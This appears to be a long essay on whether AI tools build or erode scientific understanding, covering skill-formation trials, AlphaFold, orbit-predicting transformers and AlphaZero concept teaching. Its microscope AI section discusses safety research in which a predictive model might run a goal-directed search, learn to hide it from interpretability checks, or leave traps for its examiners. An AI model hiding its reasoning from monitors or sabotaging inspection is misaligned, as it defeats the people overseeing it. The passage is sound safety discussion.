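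In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the library's main ideas and could read code that used it and find errors.

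The programmers with AI did 17% worse on the quiz, a difference of about two grades. The Decoder reports average scores of around 50% with AI and 65% without. AI did not save a significant amount of time either, because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

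They also watched recordings of every session and found six ways in which people used the assistant.

| How people used the AI assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% | 22 minutes |
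| Had it write everything | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

Only 26 people had the assistant, so each of these averages represents a handful of people. They also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with. The experiment shows that AI can stop people from learning something new, but not that it erodes skills they already have. The experiment also lasted less than an hour, while scientists learn their methods over years.

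Larger studies give mixed results. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than others on the practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), these students did not notice they had done worse. This is probably the clearest example of lost learning and an illusion occurring together. Students who used a second version of the chatbot, which gave hints instead of answers, did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

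AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied without AI for one session improved by about one standard deviation on a test, and those who studied with AI improved by about a quarter more. Some of the advantage remained a week later. Fan also describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI system assessed them and gave advice. They improved by almost one standard deviation.

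Fan suggests that the results depend on who does the thinking. People tend to learn when they do the work and AI questions, corrects or explains, and they learn little when AI does the work for them. This fits most of the evidence, but none of the experiments that Fan reviews controlled how much thinking people did. The researchers only varied which tools people used or whether they had access to AI.

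AI may also affect training by changing who works in a laboratory. Hao and colleagues found that research teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The difference in the number of senior scientists was much smaller. If AI takes over the tasks that junior scientists learn from, fewer people may acquire the skills to question its results. But junior scientists who used AI were more likely to go on to lead research, so the lower numbers do not necessarily mean worse careers.

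### Whether AI differs from earlier tools

Science has survived earlier tools that raised similar worries. Students interviewed by Eleftheriou and colleagues belong to a generation that treats AI as "the new calculator". Calculators ended some skills, such as quick long division, but mathematicians and engineers still understand division. Messeri and Crockett themselves say that the illusion of explanatory depth is not unique to AI and that scientists who rush to adopt any new tool can create a monoculture.

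They think AI is different because scientists can use it at every stage of research, a reason Heidari and Mohseni also give, and because scientists are more likely to treat it as a colleague whose judgement they can rely on. Nobody thinks a calculator understands the problem, so its users have little reason to stop thinking about the problem themselves. People have more reason to leave the thinking to a system that can explain its answers, though such a system can also teach them more.

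The history of earlier tools is therefore reassuring about a Quant that labels cells, because such a system is much like an instrument and biologists can check a sample of its labels. That history is less reassuring about a laboratory that also lets AI choose the question and make the final judgement.

### What is known about working scientists

Most of the experiments on illusions tested students or members of the public, often on subjects they knew little about. The evidence varies a great deal between steps of the argument.

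| Step in the argument | Main evidence | People studied |
|---|---|---|
| People trust AI with tasks that resemble research | Experiments on trust | People in general |
| AI users overestimate their understanding | Fernandes and colleagues; Eleftheriou and colleagues | Students and other volunteers |
| AI research covers a narrower range of topics | Hao and colleagues | Working scientists |
| Scientists do not notice the narrowing | No direct test | None |
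| Scientists believe that AI tools are neutral | Comparison with the history of science | None directly |
| AI use prevents people from learning skills | Shen and Tamkin; trials in schools | Programmers and students |

Messeri and Crockett cite evidence of considerable overoptimism in research that uses machine learning, which they think probably comes from a poor grasp of what such models can do. But in those cases the scientists' claims were too strong for the evidence, so the cases do not show what happens when a tool is right and its users mistakenly think they know why.

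Messeri and Crockett list as an open question whether expertise reduces the illusion or increases it. Specialists have more practice at explaining their subject and face colleagues who ask hard questions, which may quickly reveal gaps in their understanding. But they are also used to feeling that they understand things, and may extend that feeling to a result they have only read about.

Researchers could test whether the illusion affects experts with a version of the 2002 experiment. Scientists would study a new result in their own field, some with an AI assistant and some with only the published papers. They would rate their understanding, explain the result to a colleague without the assistant, and rate themselves again. If the illusion does affect experts, the scientists who used AI should lose more confidence than the others after trying to explain the result, and their colleagues should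 find their explanations worse than the scientists had expected.

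## AlphaFold and whether an accurate model contains an explanation

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is often nearly as accurate as a laboratory measurement. By the standard that Krenn, Pollice and colleagues adopted, running such a system does not count as understanding. But a model this accurate might have had to learn something about why proteins take the shapes they do. If it did, and people could extract what it learned, they could use that to develop a theory.

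### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold takes the chain's sequence as input and also uses similar sequences, mostly from other organisms, and known structures of related proteins. The similar sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional positions of the protein's atoms and gives each part a confidence score from 0 to 100. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts the positions of other molecules, including ligands, molecules such as drugs that attach to a protein. Systems that predict the protein and the ligand together are called co-folding models.

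AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, but not how the chain folds into it. A real chain passes through partly folded states along the way. An explanation of folding would cover which parts form first, what holds them together, and why the chain does not get stuck. AlphaFold 3 starts with randomly scattered atoms and removes the randomness step by step, but these steps come from the way engineers trained it and do not correspond to the stages of folding.

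### Whether AlphaFold learned physics

Physicists describe protein folding with an energy function, which assigns an energy to every possible shape of the chain. Stable shapes have low energy, and a protein usually settles into one of the lowest. Predicting a structure this way requires a good energy function and a way to search an enormous number of shapes.

In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued that AlphaFold 2 had learned an approximate energy function and used related sequences mainly to search for low-energy structures. They withheld those sequences and gave the model candidate structures to assess. Its confidence scores ranked the candidates by quality as well as the best existing methods did. A model that had only learned to infer structure from related sequences should have failed this test. But AlphaFold 2 may have ranked the candidates well because it had learned what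 natural proteins usually look like, not because it had learned physics.

Proteins that can switch between two folds can help distinguish between these explanations, because a good energy function should show that both shapes are stable. A review titled *AlphaFold3* describes a test on 92 such proteins, in which the model succeeded with only seven. According to the review, the researchers often attributed even these successes to structures the model had memorised.

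Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested the physics of binding more directly. They started with an enzyme that holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the enzyme's pocket help hold ATP's negatively charged tail. The researchers replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, in three ways:

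- **Removal** replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which takes away most of what holds ATP in place.
- **Packing** replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket.
- **Inversion** replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

All four co-folding models tested kept ATP in the same position after removal. After packing, two still placed it entirely inside the blocked pocket, and some predictions had overlapping atoms.

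They then made the same changes to 285 protein–ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. When the model had placed the ligand correctly in the original protein, it kept the ligand in the same place more than half the time, whichever change they made. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the share with the ligand in its original position fell only from 78% to between 42% and 52%.

Masters and colleagues also ran physics simulations of the ATP enzyme to estimate whether ATP would stay in the pocket. It was there 61% of the time in the original enzyme, 42% after removal, and never after packing or inversion. The models were partly right about removal, since ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone, but they were wrong about packing and inversion.

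Another test shows that a model can appear to respond to chemistry and still get it wrong. The researchers added methyl groups to a glucose molecule one at a time, which weakens its binding to its enzyme. The model Chai-1 placed the glucose outside the binding pocket after the first addition, and the paper counts this as the expected response. But in the simulations, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time and came loose only after the second was added.

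Masters and colleagues think the models fail because a search for related proteins probably returns the same results after a few mutations. The model then receives almost the same information as before and gives almost the same answer. This can't fully explain the failures if *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) is right, because ESMFold works from a single sequence without looking up related ones.

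Roney and Ovchinnikov used AlphaFold 2 to study the shapes of whole proteins, whereas the binding tests concerned ligands in pockets that evolution would never produce. AlphaFold may approximate the energy of natural-looking proteins well enough to be useful, but not the energy of other structures. That would make it a good tool for most of biology, but treating the approximation as a theory would be risky.

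### A transformer trained on orbits

Proteins are a difficult test case because nobody has a simple theory of folding to compare with what AlphaFold learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied planetary orbits, where the right theory is well known. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which gave good predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

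They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet had not moved.

To find out what the model had learned, they used a method they call an inductive bias probe. A few examples never determine a rule, so any learner has to fill the gaps in its own way, and how it does so shows what it treats as similar. The probe has five steps:

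1. Choose a theory to test for. In Newton's theory, what happens next depends on the *state*, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent 100 small tasks in which the right answer is a simple function of the state, and provide 100 examples of each.
3. Train a separate copy of the model on each task.
4. Give every copy the same new orbits. If the model relies on the state, orbits in similar states should receive similar answers across the copies.
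5. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

The transformer did badly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model to predict the force on each planet. To look for a law in its predictions, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the predictions. In the resulting formulas, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between the bodies.

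| Source of the predictions | Force is proportional to | Depends on distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, all five samples | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² (Newton's law) | Yes |
| Transformer, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) | Yes |
| Transformer, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) | No |
| Transformer, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) | No |
| Transformer, sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) | Yes |
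| Transformer, sample 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) | No |

The table is good evidence that the transformer's force predictions follow no simple law, though it doesn't show what they do follow. The five formulas don't show that the model contains five theories of gravity, because symbolic regression always returns its best short formula, and when none fits well, the one it returns depends on which data points happened to be sampled.

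A possible objection to the test is that the transformer, unlike the oracle, did not receive the masses. A planet much lighter than its sun moves in the same way whatever its mass, so its orbit does not show how strong the force on it is. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the model two true force values from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and again recovered a wrong law, *m*₁/*e*^*r*. In another test they rescaled the forces along each orbit so that mass no longer mattered, and the model's predictions for the planets of our solar system were still poor.

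An experiment with the board game Othello offers a clue to what such models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues took models trained to predict legal moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The models had kept the information they needed for their original task and lost some other information about the board.

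### What the experiment shows about other models

The orbit experiment shows that a model can predict very well without having the theory that generated its data. It leaves open whether transformers can learn such theories and whether larger models do.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the true force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the other values. Most of the estimates were poor, and symbolic regression again found wrong laws. But the researchers did not tell the models that the values were forces. All three models had surely read Newton's law many times, but they failed to recognise that it applied. The models are also well over a year old, and AI has become much better at mathematics since.

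*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the orbit model's design. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so it began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. The model therefore couldn't work out distances accurately enough to learn a law that depends on them.

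They fixed this by giving a new model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the model learned depended on how many earlier positions it could use. With 100, its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account, while with only two it encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly, as in Newton's. Two positions are enough in Newton's theory because they give a planet's location and velocity.

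The Kepler-like models made better predictions because a longer record reduces the effect of noise. Someone who chose the most accurate model would have chosen one without Newton's force. Liu and colleagues also found the forces only because they knew what to look for, and a scientist studying an unexplained system would not know this.

A model may represent the right quantities without using them well. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) found that training a transformer to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved its orbit forecasts. But across the paper's experiments, more accurate outputs of physical quantities did not always lead to more reliable long-term predictions.

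### Turning a network into an equation

A network designed so that a law can be extracted from it can give a much clearer result. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons).

One component of their network calculates how two bodies affect each other. The network adds up these effects for each body and divides the total by a number it learns for that body. This copies the structure of Newton's second law, in which acceleration is force divided by mass, so the researchers could read the component's output as a force and the learned number as a mass. They also built in Newton's third law, that two bodies pull on each other with equal force in opposite directions.

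After training, they applied symbolic regression to the force component alone. The search tested more than a hundred million formulas and scored them on accuracy and simplicity. The best was

**F** = −*G* *M*₁*M*₂ **r**/*r*³,

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and *r* is its length. One factor of *r* cancels, which leaves Newton's inverse-square law.

The formula predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. The researchers also used it to re-estimate the masses, which cut the average error from about 9% to 1.6%. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that barely affect the others, such as small moons. The formula should also work for distances and masses far outside the training data, where the network would be unreliable.

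This was a rediscovery, and knowing the answer made it easier. The network produced the law of gravity after people had supplied the laws of motion. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that this worked only because they had built in so much physics, and that their choice of coordinates and logarithmic units also helped.

### New physics in a dusty plasma

Physicists at Emory University used a similar approach on dusty plasma, a system they did not fully understand. Dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small particles floating in it. The particles repel one another, but gas flowing past each one leaves a wake that also affects its neighbours. As a result, one particle can push another harder than the other pushes back.

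In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) tracked groups of 9 to 18 plastic particles, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, as they swirled through a plasma. They trained three small networks together, one each for the force between two particles, the forces from the surroundings, and drag. The combined model accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the particles' acceleration in data not used in training.

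An accurate total force does not show that each component force is right, because errors in the components could cancel out. The physicists therefore calculated each particle's mass twice, once from the drag and once from its interactions with other particles. The two results agreed closely.

To get from the networks to physics, they fitted the predicted forces to a known formula for charged particles in a plasma, rather than searching for a new equation, and looked at where standard assumptions failed. The distance over which the force fades depended on the size of the particles, although physicists had usually assumed that it depended only on the plasma. The assumed relation between charge and mass also failed. In the simplest theory, charge is proportional to a particle's diameter, and so to the cube root of its mass. In the experiments, charge was proportional to mass raised to a power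 between 0.30 and 0.80, with higher powers at higher gas pressure. At a power of 0.80, a particle eight times as heavy would carry about five times the charge instead of twice.

Yu and colleagues then checked whether their method could have created these deviations. They simulated particles that obeyed the standard assumptions and ran the same analysis. It recovered the particles' charges and masses correctly, so the deviations in the experiments are probably real.

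The work appeared in *PNAS* in 2025 and won one of the journal's annual prizes, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026). In eScienceCommons' *AI reveals new physics in dusty plasma* (2025), Justin Burton, who led the experiments, stressed that the method "is not a black box". That is fair, since people chose what each network would represent and could test each one separately. But the physicists still don't know why charge depends on mass in this way. Collisions in the gas would naturally explain the effect of pressure, except that they should lower the power, and the measured power rises. The result gives theorists a precise pattern to explain, as Kepler's ellipses did before Newton's law explained them.

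### When extraction worked

In both successful cases, a separate part of the network represented the quantity the researchers wanted to understand, whereas the original orbit transformer had no such part. This separation let them study the force between two bodies without interpreting the rest of the model.

The researchers also built in general physical principles, which had to hold for the system they were studying. Assuming Newton's third law helped Lemos and colleagues, but it would have prevented the Emory team from seeing that the forces between their particles were unequal. Reinbold, Kageorge and colleagues also needed some general principles to recover a model of a weakly turbulent fluid from imperfect measurements (*Robust learning from noisy, incomplete, high-dimensional experimental data*, 2021).

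It also helped that short formulas described the forces well, and that people could check the results independently, using known masses in one case and two separate estimates of mass in the other. The checks mattered because a formula fitted only to a network's output might reproduce the network's mistakes.

AlphaFold meets few of these conditions. Its designers did not give it a separate component for the force between two atoms, and there may be no short formula for how a protein chain folds. Biologists already know the basic forces involved, but they lack a manageable account of how thousands of these forces combine in a particular protein, and symbolic regression probably cannot provide one. Studying the features inside biological models is more promising.

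### Whether opacity is the real obstacle

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan disputes the assumption made so far that people must know how a model works internally to learn from it. She argues that the main limit on understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to explain.

Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin could stay where it was with up to 70% of its neighbours of the other kind. The model can be programmed in any language, and people can use it to think about segregation without knowing how the program works. But at first it showed only how segregation *could* arise. Although the model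 was completely transparent, it couldn't explain real neighbourhoods without evidence linking it to them. Social scientists needed to show that such preferences influence where people move, and they began to collect that evidence only years later.

This argument accounts for much of what happened with AlphaFold. Experiments support its predictions of natural protein structures, so the link is strong for questions about a protein's shape. But when the question is why a ligand binds where it does, Masters and colleagues found evidence against the link without looking inside any of the models.

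The argument is weaker as a reason not to worry about opacity. Everyone who uses Schelling's model knows its central idea, that mild preferences can produce strong segregation, and so knows what evidence to look for. Nobody can state the corresponding idea in AlphaFold. Sullivan accepts that some details of a model matter for some questions. People need to know at least which features of a protein AlphaFold's predictions depend on before they can test whether the same features matter in nature. Not knowing them makes the link between the model and real proteins harder to establish.

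In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) responds to Sullivan by treating machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves without giving the mechanism. Kepler's ellipses, a classic example, did not explain gravity, but anyone could write them down, so Newton could show that his law implied them. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, tens of millions of them rated highly accurate, but no one has yet found a comparably short description of what they have in common.

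## Microscope AI and the chess grandmasters

If a trained model contains knowledge that people lack, someone still has to extract it and teach it to others before it adds to human understanding. *Microscope AI* is a proposal to use advanced AI mainly for this purpose. People would study the model and act on what they learn, instead of letting the model act.

### The proposal

Hubinger (2019) described the idea of microscope AI in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, after long discussions with Olah, who at the time led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) In the comments on the post, Olah called it a pretty accurate description of his views and said that Nick Cammarata had coined the term "microscope AI".

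Olah's example is Google Translate. People normally use it for its translations. A microscope would instead be an interface that let them see everything the system had implicitly learned about languages.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, set out a procedure that amounts to four steps:

1. Train a model to predict some data that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to check that it only predicts and does not search for actions that would achieve a goal.
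2. Use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data.
3. Teach people what it has learned.
4. Let people make the decisions.

The main purpose of microscope AI was safety. An agent with the wrong goal can do harm by pursuing it, while a model that people only study takes no actions in the world. Human understanding was the means, because if the model doesn't act, someone else has to understand what it has learned. The 2019 post also allowed that the insights might guide actions "in some automated way" without a person in the loop. That version might be just as safe, but it wouldn't require anyone to understand the insights.

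### Whether microscopes could compete with agents

Olah agreed with most of the case against his idea. Agents can do more than models that people only inspect, so developers have strong reasons to build agents. He thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, and placed more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for dangerous flaws before release. But he thought much better tools, or a change in what machine-learning researchers value, might make microscopes practical. Hubinger added that a group of developers with a strong lead over its rivals could rely on microscopes alone for quite some time.

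In the 2020 overview, Hubinger separates the cost of building a microscope from its value. Predictive models were already successful, so training one would probably be affordable, but nobody knew how much it would cost to extract what the model had learned. The value depends on the task. An organisation that makes a few important decisions can have a well-informed person make each of them. This isn't practical for thousands of small decisions, and better understanding does little for tasks that need fine motor control. People could, however, use the knowledge from a microscope to build other systems safely for such tasks.

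Developers have since mostly chosen agents, as Olah feared. With the Navier–Stokes proof and the ART enzyme system, people received a result from agents and then had to work out what it meant. They would have to understand the model's knowledge before they could use it if they relied on microscope AI instead.

### Whether interpretability would scale

Olah was unusually optimistic that people could fully understand a large network. He compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable code, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. His colleague Gabriel Goh suggested that the readable version should be able to replace the original network without losing accuracy.

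Olah expected models to become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again as they improved. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. More capable models have clearer concepts, as Olah had found when comparing image classifiers. Beyond human ability, he thought, concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien. Hubinger replied that people might still be able to interpret such models with AI assistance. That might be enough for safety, but the AI assistant could end up understanding the model while the people did not.

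Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, found the evidence weak. People may be unable to find the concepts a network uses, even when those concepts are easy to understand. Neuroscientists, for example, cannot identify the familiar concepts in a human brain from its wiring. Olah's team had by then explained parts of an image classifier, but only by inspecting its neurons and connections by hand, and Filan did not expect that to work for much larger models.

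Filan also proposed Go as a test. Go programs stronger than AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had been freely available for some time, and players had changed their openings after studying the programs' moves. But Filan knew of nothing new that anyone had learned about Go by looking *inside* the programs, though it was unclear how hard people had tried. Olah had earlier guessed that such a program must use abstractions human players lack, and hoped people could understand them with effort.

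### Whether the model might become an agent

The safety argument assumes that a model can predict without pursuing goals, but good prediction may require planning. For example, to predict a strong chess player's next move, a model has to work out which moves are good. Hubinger thought that any model able to identify the best action in a situation probably has to run some kind of search for good actions. It may therefore be impossible, at least with the available tools, to separate a pure model of the world from a planner. Hubinger proposed checking for such a search throughout training and stopping at the first sign of one, which works only if the tools detect the search before the model learns to hide it.

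Steven Byrnes argued in the comments that the important safety feature is narrower, namely that a microscope should not take into account how its outputs will affect the world, because a system that ignores those effects has no reason to manipulate anyone. He still considered it an open question whether a powerful model can be trained safely. He half-joked about training one in an underground bunker, cutting the power and digging it out for inspection, and noted that even then it might have left traps on its hard drive for its examiners.

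These worries are about models far more capable than the ones people could interpret in 2019. Researchers can use a system that poses no danger to test the middle steps, which are finding new knowledge inside a model and teaching it to people.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

The closest thing to a full test of microscope AI used chess. AlphaZero, built by DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a search explores how the game might continue. AlphaZero is not strictly a microscope AI, because it chooses moves, but its actions are confined to the board.

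McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). They had released a longer account in 2023 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

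The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. When the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, *z*. A concept is another list of the same length, *v*. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a score, *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present.

To find new concepts without human labels, they compared plans. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it contains more of some concept, that concept should score higher at every step *t* of the preferred line than at the same step of a worse one:

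*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(worse).

When the point of a plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between those might be arbitrary. Among the vectors that satisfy all the inequalities, they looked for the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero and keeps the concept simple. (As printed, the inequalities also allow a vector of nothing but zeros, so the program presumably demanded a minimum margin.)

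Suppose, as an invented example, that each position is described by only two numbers. The preferred line gives (3, 1) and then (4, 1), while the worse line gives (2, 1) and then (2, 2). The vector (1, 0) satisfies both inequalities, because 3 and 4 are both more than 2. The vector (0, 1) fails at the second step, where it gives 1 for the preferred line and 2 for the worse one. The reason for the plan could therefore be whatever the first number measures, but not what the second measures.

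Schut and colleagues first tried the method on known concepts. Vectors for the presence of a particular piece satisfied the inequalities in about 99% of unseen cases, and vectors for strategic themes did so in about 92%. For concepts built into Stockfish, a conventional chess program, the figure was only 76%. When the researchers shifted the network's activity towards a theme's vector, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses these vectors.

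### Selecting new and teachable concepts

The researchers searched for new concepts only in positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version from earlier in its training chose different moves. Such positions probably involve something AlphaZero learned late. They found 3,974 such positions in 1,308 games. The resulting concepts then had to pass two filters.

The first filter tested whether another AI system could learn the concept. For each concept, the researchers collected positions that exemplified it and looked for a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned much more from these positions than from random ones from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

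The second filter was meant to keep only concepts that were new to people. The researchers gave the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and recorded its internal activity for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main patterns of activity in each set. A concept passed if the patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

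A concept can pass the second filter and still be known to humans. The filter shows only that the concept fits AlphaZero's play better than it fits a sample of human play, as represented by AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster might know an idea that rarely appears in games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that most new ideas in chess are related to old ones, and that judging novelty is partly subjective.

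### How the grandmasters learned

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The researchers gave each player puzzles for a different set of three or four concepts, in order to try more concepts overall. They dropped positions with a known theoretical solution and those where AlphaZero's evaluation was unstable.

The experiment had three phases, which the players completed at home:

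- **Before teaching**, they spent two hours on four puzzles for each concept, choosing a move and writing down their reasoning.
- **During teaching**, they spent one hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main lines of play.
- **After teaching**, they spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's reasoning was sound. Schut and colleagues published the scores without saying whose they were.

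| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(For the fourth player the paper prints a gain of 6 points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16.)

### A bishop move that provokes a weakness

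One puzzle comes from the opening, with White to play the ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can attack it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3.

White loses no time this way, even though the bishop takes two moves to reach e3. The position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight there, with Black to move, except that Black has a pawn on h6. That pawn leaves Black's king more exposed once it castles kingside.

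The weakness matters several moves later. In one of AlphaZero's lines, White gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. When players sacrifice a queen, it is usually for an immediate attack. Here White continues to develop the other pieces and has the better position because Black's king is vulnerable. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

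After seeing these lines, the grandmaster wrote that the bishop move "is clever as it provokes h6". Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but Schut and colleagues think that using it to prepare a slow queen sacrifice is new. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn in front of White's king, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

This player solved none of the four puzzles before being taught the concept and two afterwards. One of these two required a bishop move that forces a black rook onto a passive square before White starts to play on the other side of the board. The researchers describe what the puzzles have in common as improving one's pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses, but warn that this description may not capture the concept fully. They also compared the concept's vector with those of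 known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

### What the scores leave open

Scores improved for all four players and for 8 of the 13 concepts. They stayed the same for three concepts and fell for two. On average, players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept after teaching. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average. But the changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight rises and two falls, and no such set of 13 numbers has a standard error below about 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

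The study also had no control group, so it is unclear what the players learned. Seeing AlphaZero's answers may have encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. The puzzles after teaching may also have been easier than those before it. The researchers assigned them at random, which prevents a systematic bias, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, a few easy ones could change the result.

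The most informative control group would have studied interesting AlphaZero lines chosen without the concept vectors. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, and the researchers used the network's internals only to decide which positions to show. Go players had already learned from programs' moves alone. If a control group had improved just as much, the players would still have learned from AlphaZero, but looking inside it would have added nothing. The researchers made a similar comparison with AI students, which learned faster from positions chosen with the concept vectors, but people may learn differently.

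Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero causes another problem, because some positions have several good moves. In one puzzle, Black could force a draw at once or keep playing without risk, and AlphaZero forced the draw. The grandmaster objected that this was the worst choice in practice, since a human opponent might go wrong. AlphaZero had learned by playing opponents as strong as itself, so its training did not favor positions in which a weaker player would make mistakes. The grandmaster was right about human chess, and understood the position well enough to explain why AlphaZero's move was wrong to copy.

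The experiment mainly measured the last of Heidari and Mohseni's three abilities, extending an idea to new problems. Players had to use an idea in positions they had not seen, without help. Many of the experiments on chatbots show that this is a better test of understanding than asking whether an explanation made sense. But nobody asked the players to state the concept or teach it to a colleague, and nobody tested them again months later. A chess player can use an idea without being able to put it into words, but scientists usually need to state an idea before others can criticise it.

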